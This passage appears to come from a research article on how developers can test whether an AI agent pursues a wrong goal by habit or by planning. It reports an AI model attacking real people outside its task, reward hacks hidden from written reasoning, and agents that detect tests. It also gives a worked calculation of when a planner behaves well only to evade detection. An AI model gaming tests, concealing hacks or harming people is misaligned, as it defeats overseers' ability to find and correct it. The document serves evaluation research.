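The first two rows of this table give Schulz and Scheuber's predictions for an agent that keeps working for the devalued outcome. The last two rows add planners that would also keep working for it:

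| Why the agent carries on | Brief and long training | Knows which outcome each response earns | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Carries on about equally after both | Poorly | Still carries on |
| Excess habit | Carries on only after long training | Yes | Stops |
| Planner that wants something else | Carries on after both | Yes | Still carries on |
| Planner that infers the old values still apply | Carries on mainly after long training | Yes | Still carries on |

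If an agent knows the results of its actions and keeps taking them even after silencing, the developer should suspect that the agent has another goal or has misjudged its situation.

To identify a planner's goal, the developer has to devalue each suspected goal in turn. In the corridor with four agents, devaluing the coin stopped only the lookahead coin-seeker, and devaluing the wall would stop only the lookahead wall-seeker. Both cached agents would keep walking in either case, so this test can't identify the goal behind a habit.

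The devaluation itself can also fail. Setting a reward to zero changes what the agent earns, but a planner whose goal is to reach the wall itself has no reason to stop when the wall earns nothing. Researchers should therefore offer the outcome directly, in the same setting as the final test, and check that the agent turns it down. The setting matters because Garrett's simulated agents refused food elsewhere but still worked for it at the lever.

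### Telling an agent that its reward is worthless

Telling a language model that an outcome is worthless is much easier than training it to treat the outcome that way, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent has learned that one button earns blue tokens and another earns red ones, and then reads that blue tokens are worthless. It may stop pressing the first button because it predicts that doing so would earn blue tokens, which it no longer values. But it may instead take the message as an instruction to stop, since developers train language models to follow instructions. Or it may have learned about devaluation experiments from its training text and be copying what the subjects usually do.

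Researchers could rule out a simple reaction to the wording by mislabeling the buttons, so that the one marked "blue" earns red tokens and the one marked "red" earns blue tokens. After reading that blue tokens are worthless, an agent that reacts to the word would avoid the button marked "blue", while an agent that predicts the outcome would avoid the button marked "red". A second group of copies should read that a token that neither button earns is worthless. If these copies also stop pressing, the agents are reacting to the tone of the message.

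An obedient agent could still pass by working out which button the user now wants it to avoid. The agent would be using lookahead, but the result would reveal little about what it wants without instructions. An agent with a wrong goal might drop that goal whenever someone calls it worthless and return to it later.

Experiments on people also show that being told something can have a different effect from experiencing it. Schulz and Scheuber describe a study in which some participants received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups later showed the same fear response to the face. But when the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer responded.

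### A copy that only reads about the training

Training creates a similar problem. An agent that has pressed a button thousands of times might keep pressing it because training built a habit, or because it has read that long training produces habits. Schulz and Scheuber propose a control they call a told copy, which is the same model before this training, with the training examples or a description of the training history in its prompt. The told copy takes the same test.

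If the copy that was only told about the training persists in the same way, the experiment can't distinguish a trained habit from the effect of reading about one. If it doesn't persist, training probably added something that the description did not. Researchers must first show that the copy can use such a description in a separate task, because a small model may fail to use it. Even then, Schulz and Scheuber warn that reading about training may affect a model differently from going through it.

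The silencing step doesn't need the told copy. The agent reads the same prompt before and after silencing, so text it has read can't explain a change in its behavior. However, the researchers have to find a pathway that carries only the habit, which is hard because the parts of current networks are usually entangled. They should also check that silencing leaves unrelated abilities intact, because general damage might make the agent stop responding.

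In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber wrote that the experiment "has not been run", and none of the 43 related studies they reviewed included a told copy. But a preprint by Schulz shows that part of the design is practical. Schulz trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. That experiment did not include a told copy either.

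### Sampling many contexts

A cached wrong goal should depend on cues, so a developer can look for it by testing the agent in many different contexts. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the cue is. If the agent misbehaves in a share *p* of contexts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the cue appears in 1% of contexts, 300 tests miss it about 5% of the time. If it appears in 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 tests to have the same chance of missing it.

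The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. Testing the coin agent on another 100,000 levels with the coin at the end would not have revealed its wrong goal. A lookahead agent's wrong goal also shows only where it conflicts with the intended one, so a few levels where the two goals conflict are more useful than any number of other levels.

A test that changes the context shouldn't also make the task harder, or a developer may mistake incompetence for a wrong goal. Arghal and colleagues avoided this by rotating their grids, reflecting them, or swapping the start and the goal, all of which kept the shortest path the same length. But testing many rotated grids would not have revealed GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys unless the agent saw a key in one of them.

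Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, describes a more systematic way to measure whether an agent responds to the right information. Each test has a correct action, which Jia fixes in advance and hides from the model. The model picks one of six actions, such as choosing option A, refusing or postponing the decision. Jia then changes either the information that should decide the action or a detail that shouldn't matter. The score is:

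score = P(correct action after a relevant change) − P(needless change after an irrelevant one)

An agent that responds correctly to 95% of relevant changes but changes its action after 10% of irrelevant ones scores 0.85. An agent that follows a surface cue does badly on both parts of the score.

In one set of tests, Jia replaced the decisive information with information from a different case. GPT-5.4-mini acted on the substituted information 95.8% of the time. A simple program that checked whether the information belonged to the current case reduced this rate to 3.3%. The model had followed a familiar kind of field in the prompt without checking that it applied, as expected of a cue-bound response.

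Jia's score also helped predict whether AI models would find the file that needed fixing in real software problems. Across 300 problems and six AI models, a statistical model that used information such as the AI model's confidence ranked a success above a failure 87.3% of the time. Adding Jia's score raised this to 93.5%.

But a high score doesn't show that an agent looks ahead. In some of the tests, the decisive information included a code for the correct action, so an agent could follow the code without predicting anything. A planner with a wrong goal could also score well if that goal led to the correct action in every test.

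### Changing where actions lead

A lookahead agent should switch to a different action when that action becomes the way to its goal. A shortcut can test whether an agent does this, but as the corridor example showed, a shortcut to a place where both goals coincide doesn't reveal which one the agent is pursuing. A developer can learn both whether the agent looks ahead and which goal it is pursuing by changing what its actions do.

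Suppose an agent handles support tickets. In training, its "resolve" tool always fixed the customer's problem and closed the ticket, while its "patch" tool did neither. The developers want problems fixed, but the agent may have learned to close tickets. In a separate phase, without any tickets, they show the agent that the tools have changed. They try this with two identical copies, each with a different change:

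| Agent | "Resolve" only closes, "patch" only fixes | "Resolve" only fixes, "patch" only closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cached | Uses "resolve" | Uses "resolve" |
| Lookahead, wants problems fixed | Uses "patch" | Uses "resolve" |
| Lookahead, wants tickets closed | Uses "resolve" | Uses "patch" |

Developers need both changes to tell the three agents apart. After the first, an agent that wants tickets closed behaves just like a cached agent, and after the second, an agent that wants problems fixed does. Using both also shows what a cached agent will do when the tools change, which may be all the developers need to know to prevent harm. It doesn't reveal what the cached agent's habit is for.

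Developers could misread the results in several ways. An agent that uses a successor representation may stay with "resolve", and so may a lookahead agent that hasn't noticed the change. To check whether the agent noticed, developers should ask it what each tool now does. If the tool descriptions include the new effects, an agent might choose "patch" because its description shares words with the request. This would look like lookahead but could be a cached response to matching words.

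### Reading and editing plans inside the network

If a developer can find an agent's plan in its activations, the plan may show where the agent is heading before it gets there. The developer can put the intended goal and a suspected proxy in different places and see which one the plan leads to. This test works even if the agent gets stuck on the way.

But a probe can make a cached agent look as if it plans. If an agent always repeats the same routine, a probe may predict its next ten actions from its activations even though the agent planned none of them. Editing the activations helps distinguish such an agent from one that plans. If a developer writes in a different plan and the agent follows it, as the Sokoban agent did, its behavior depends on the plan. The developer also needs to try random edits of the same size for comparison.

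Seeing the agent follow an edited plan doesn't tell the developer what the agent's goal is. To find out, the developer could edit the activations so that the planned route looks blocked, then see what the agent plans instead. If its new plans keep leading to the wall by different routes, the wall is probably its goal. A cached agent could switch to another route only if it had practiced one.

An edit may fail because the agent doesn't plan, or because the researchers changed only one of several copies of the plan, as could have happened when Arghal's group edited a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B. Finding a harmless plan could also falsely reassure a developer if something later in the network overrides it, as happens in the chess network.

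### Deleting and rewriting the reasoning

Many language-model agents write down their reasoning, which is much easier to edit than their activations. If an agent chooses an action because it predicted a good result, deleting the prediction should sometimes change the choice. In four-in-a-row, deleting the discussion of a move often changed the agent's choice.

Rewriting a prediction can be more informative than deleting it. Suppose an agent has written that a command will remove old log files and keep the customer records. A developer edits the prediction so that the command will remove both, then lets the agent choose whether to run it. An agent that cares about the records and acts on its predictions should not run the command. If it does, it may be following a habit, or it may have considered the prediction and not care about the records.

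Both edits can give misleading results. The agent might repeat the deleted prediction within a forward pass, so its behavior doesn't change even though it looked ahead. It might also stop because the word "customer" triggers a refusal learned in training. The developer can check for the second problem by using the same alarming words in a prediction of a harmless result.

A simpler test is to ask the agent what its action will do and compare the answer with its behavior. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software that others might install. AISI then recreated the situation in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked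 directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. AISI found similar results in models from other developers.

These models could predict the harm when asked, but they acted anyway. That fits either a cached agent that doesn't use its knowledge when choosing an action or a planner that predicts the harm but gives it little weight. To tell these apart, researchers could insert the model's own prediction into its reasoning just before it acts. A cached agent might then stop, because the prediction is now in its context, while a planner that gives the harm little weight should carry on.

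### What a reasoning trace can leave out

Reading a trace is the easiest way to look for a wrong goal, because an agent may write down what it is trying to do, but a trace can easily mislead evaluators. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the agent writes that the situation is a simulation.

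Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which pressure against shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts here were reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change during training |
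|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking seems to have become more common, but a developer who read only the traces would have seen far less talk of it and might have concluded that the model was improving. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the features of the solutions, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2).

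In a comparable run, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant after the researchers removed the reasoning from view. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease. The run wasn't part of any model Google released, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts.

The finding doesn't show whether the model was planning to hide anything. Training may have rewarded traces without certain words, and the model may have learned to avoid those words as a cached response. Either way, deleting parts of the trace becomes a weaker test, because a developer can't delete a thought the model never wrote. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew when it came out because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

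### Agents that suspect a test

A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

An agent's belief that it is being tested matters more if the agent can foresee what will happen if it fails. Suppose a planner has a wrong goal and assigns probability *q* to being in a test. Pursuing the goal now is worth 10 if the situation is real and 0 if it is a test, because the developers would retrain the agent. Behaving well and waiting for a better opportunity is worth 6. Pursuing the goal now has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*), so the planner does it only if *q* is below 0.4. If the planner is 90% sure it is in a test, it will behave well and the developers will learn nothing about its goal.

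A cached agent can't make this calculation, but it may still behave differently in tests. If its training environments looked like tests, a test's appearance could trigger the good behavior it learned in training. A developer can check for this by changing signs of a test, such as fake company names or suspiciously tidy files, one at a time. A planner is harder to catch this way, since it will behave well as long as the remaining evidence convinces it that it is in a test.

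An agent can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior, or whether the change is for better or worse.

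This problem affects probes and edits less than behavioral tests, because probes and edits don't depend only on the agent's actions. They can still fail, since a planner that classifies its situation as a test may not form a harmful plan for them to find.

### Which tests to run first

A developer usually won't know whether an agent acts from habit or looks ahead. The tests below are in the order in which it makes sense to run them:

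| Test | Cached agent with a wrong goal | Lookahead agent with a wrong goal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample many contexts | Misbehaves when certain cues appear | Misbehaves where its goal conflicts with the intended one | The sample lacks the cue or never separates the goals |
| Change where actions lead | Keeps its old actions | Switches to actions that now serve its goal | A general habit looks like planning |
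| Devalue a suspected goal | Carries on | Stops | The agent obeys an instruction, or the devaluation fails |
| Rewrite the reasoning | Changes little | Follows the new prediction | Words in the text act as cues |
| Edit plans or silence pathways | Stops if its habit is silenced | Follows an edited plan | Researchers can't find the right part of the network |

Sampling the agent's behavior comes first because it can reveal harmful behavior in either kind of agent and doesn't require access to the agent's network. The sample should include situations where the intended goal would lead to different behavior than each proxy the developer can think of. Any misbehavior in the sample also suggests which goals to test for next.

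The developer should then change where actions lead in the situations where the agent misbehaved. If the agent switches to new actions that serve the same wrong goal, it is probably choosing actions by predicting their outcomes, and devaluing that goal can confirm that the agent is pursuing it. If it keeps its old actions, the developer should check that it has learned of the change before concluding that it acts from habit. If it does act from habit, the developer's time is best spent sampling its behavior in more contexts, because a habit found in one context is a poor guide to what the agent does in others.

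Tests that edit the agent's reasoning or network come later because they take more work and are most useful once the developer has a specific explanation to test. They become a priority if the agent seems to plan ahead, because a planner that suspects it is being tested can pass all the behavioral tests even if its goal is wrong.

A developer shouldn't stop testing when sampling finds no problem. A capable agent that passes may have the right goal, but it may also have a wrong goal that the tests never separated from the right one, or it may have recognized the tests. From the start, the developer should vary the cues that could reveal a test, and should look inside the network even if the agent passes. An agent that looks ahead also needs testing again after it learns something important about its situation.
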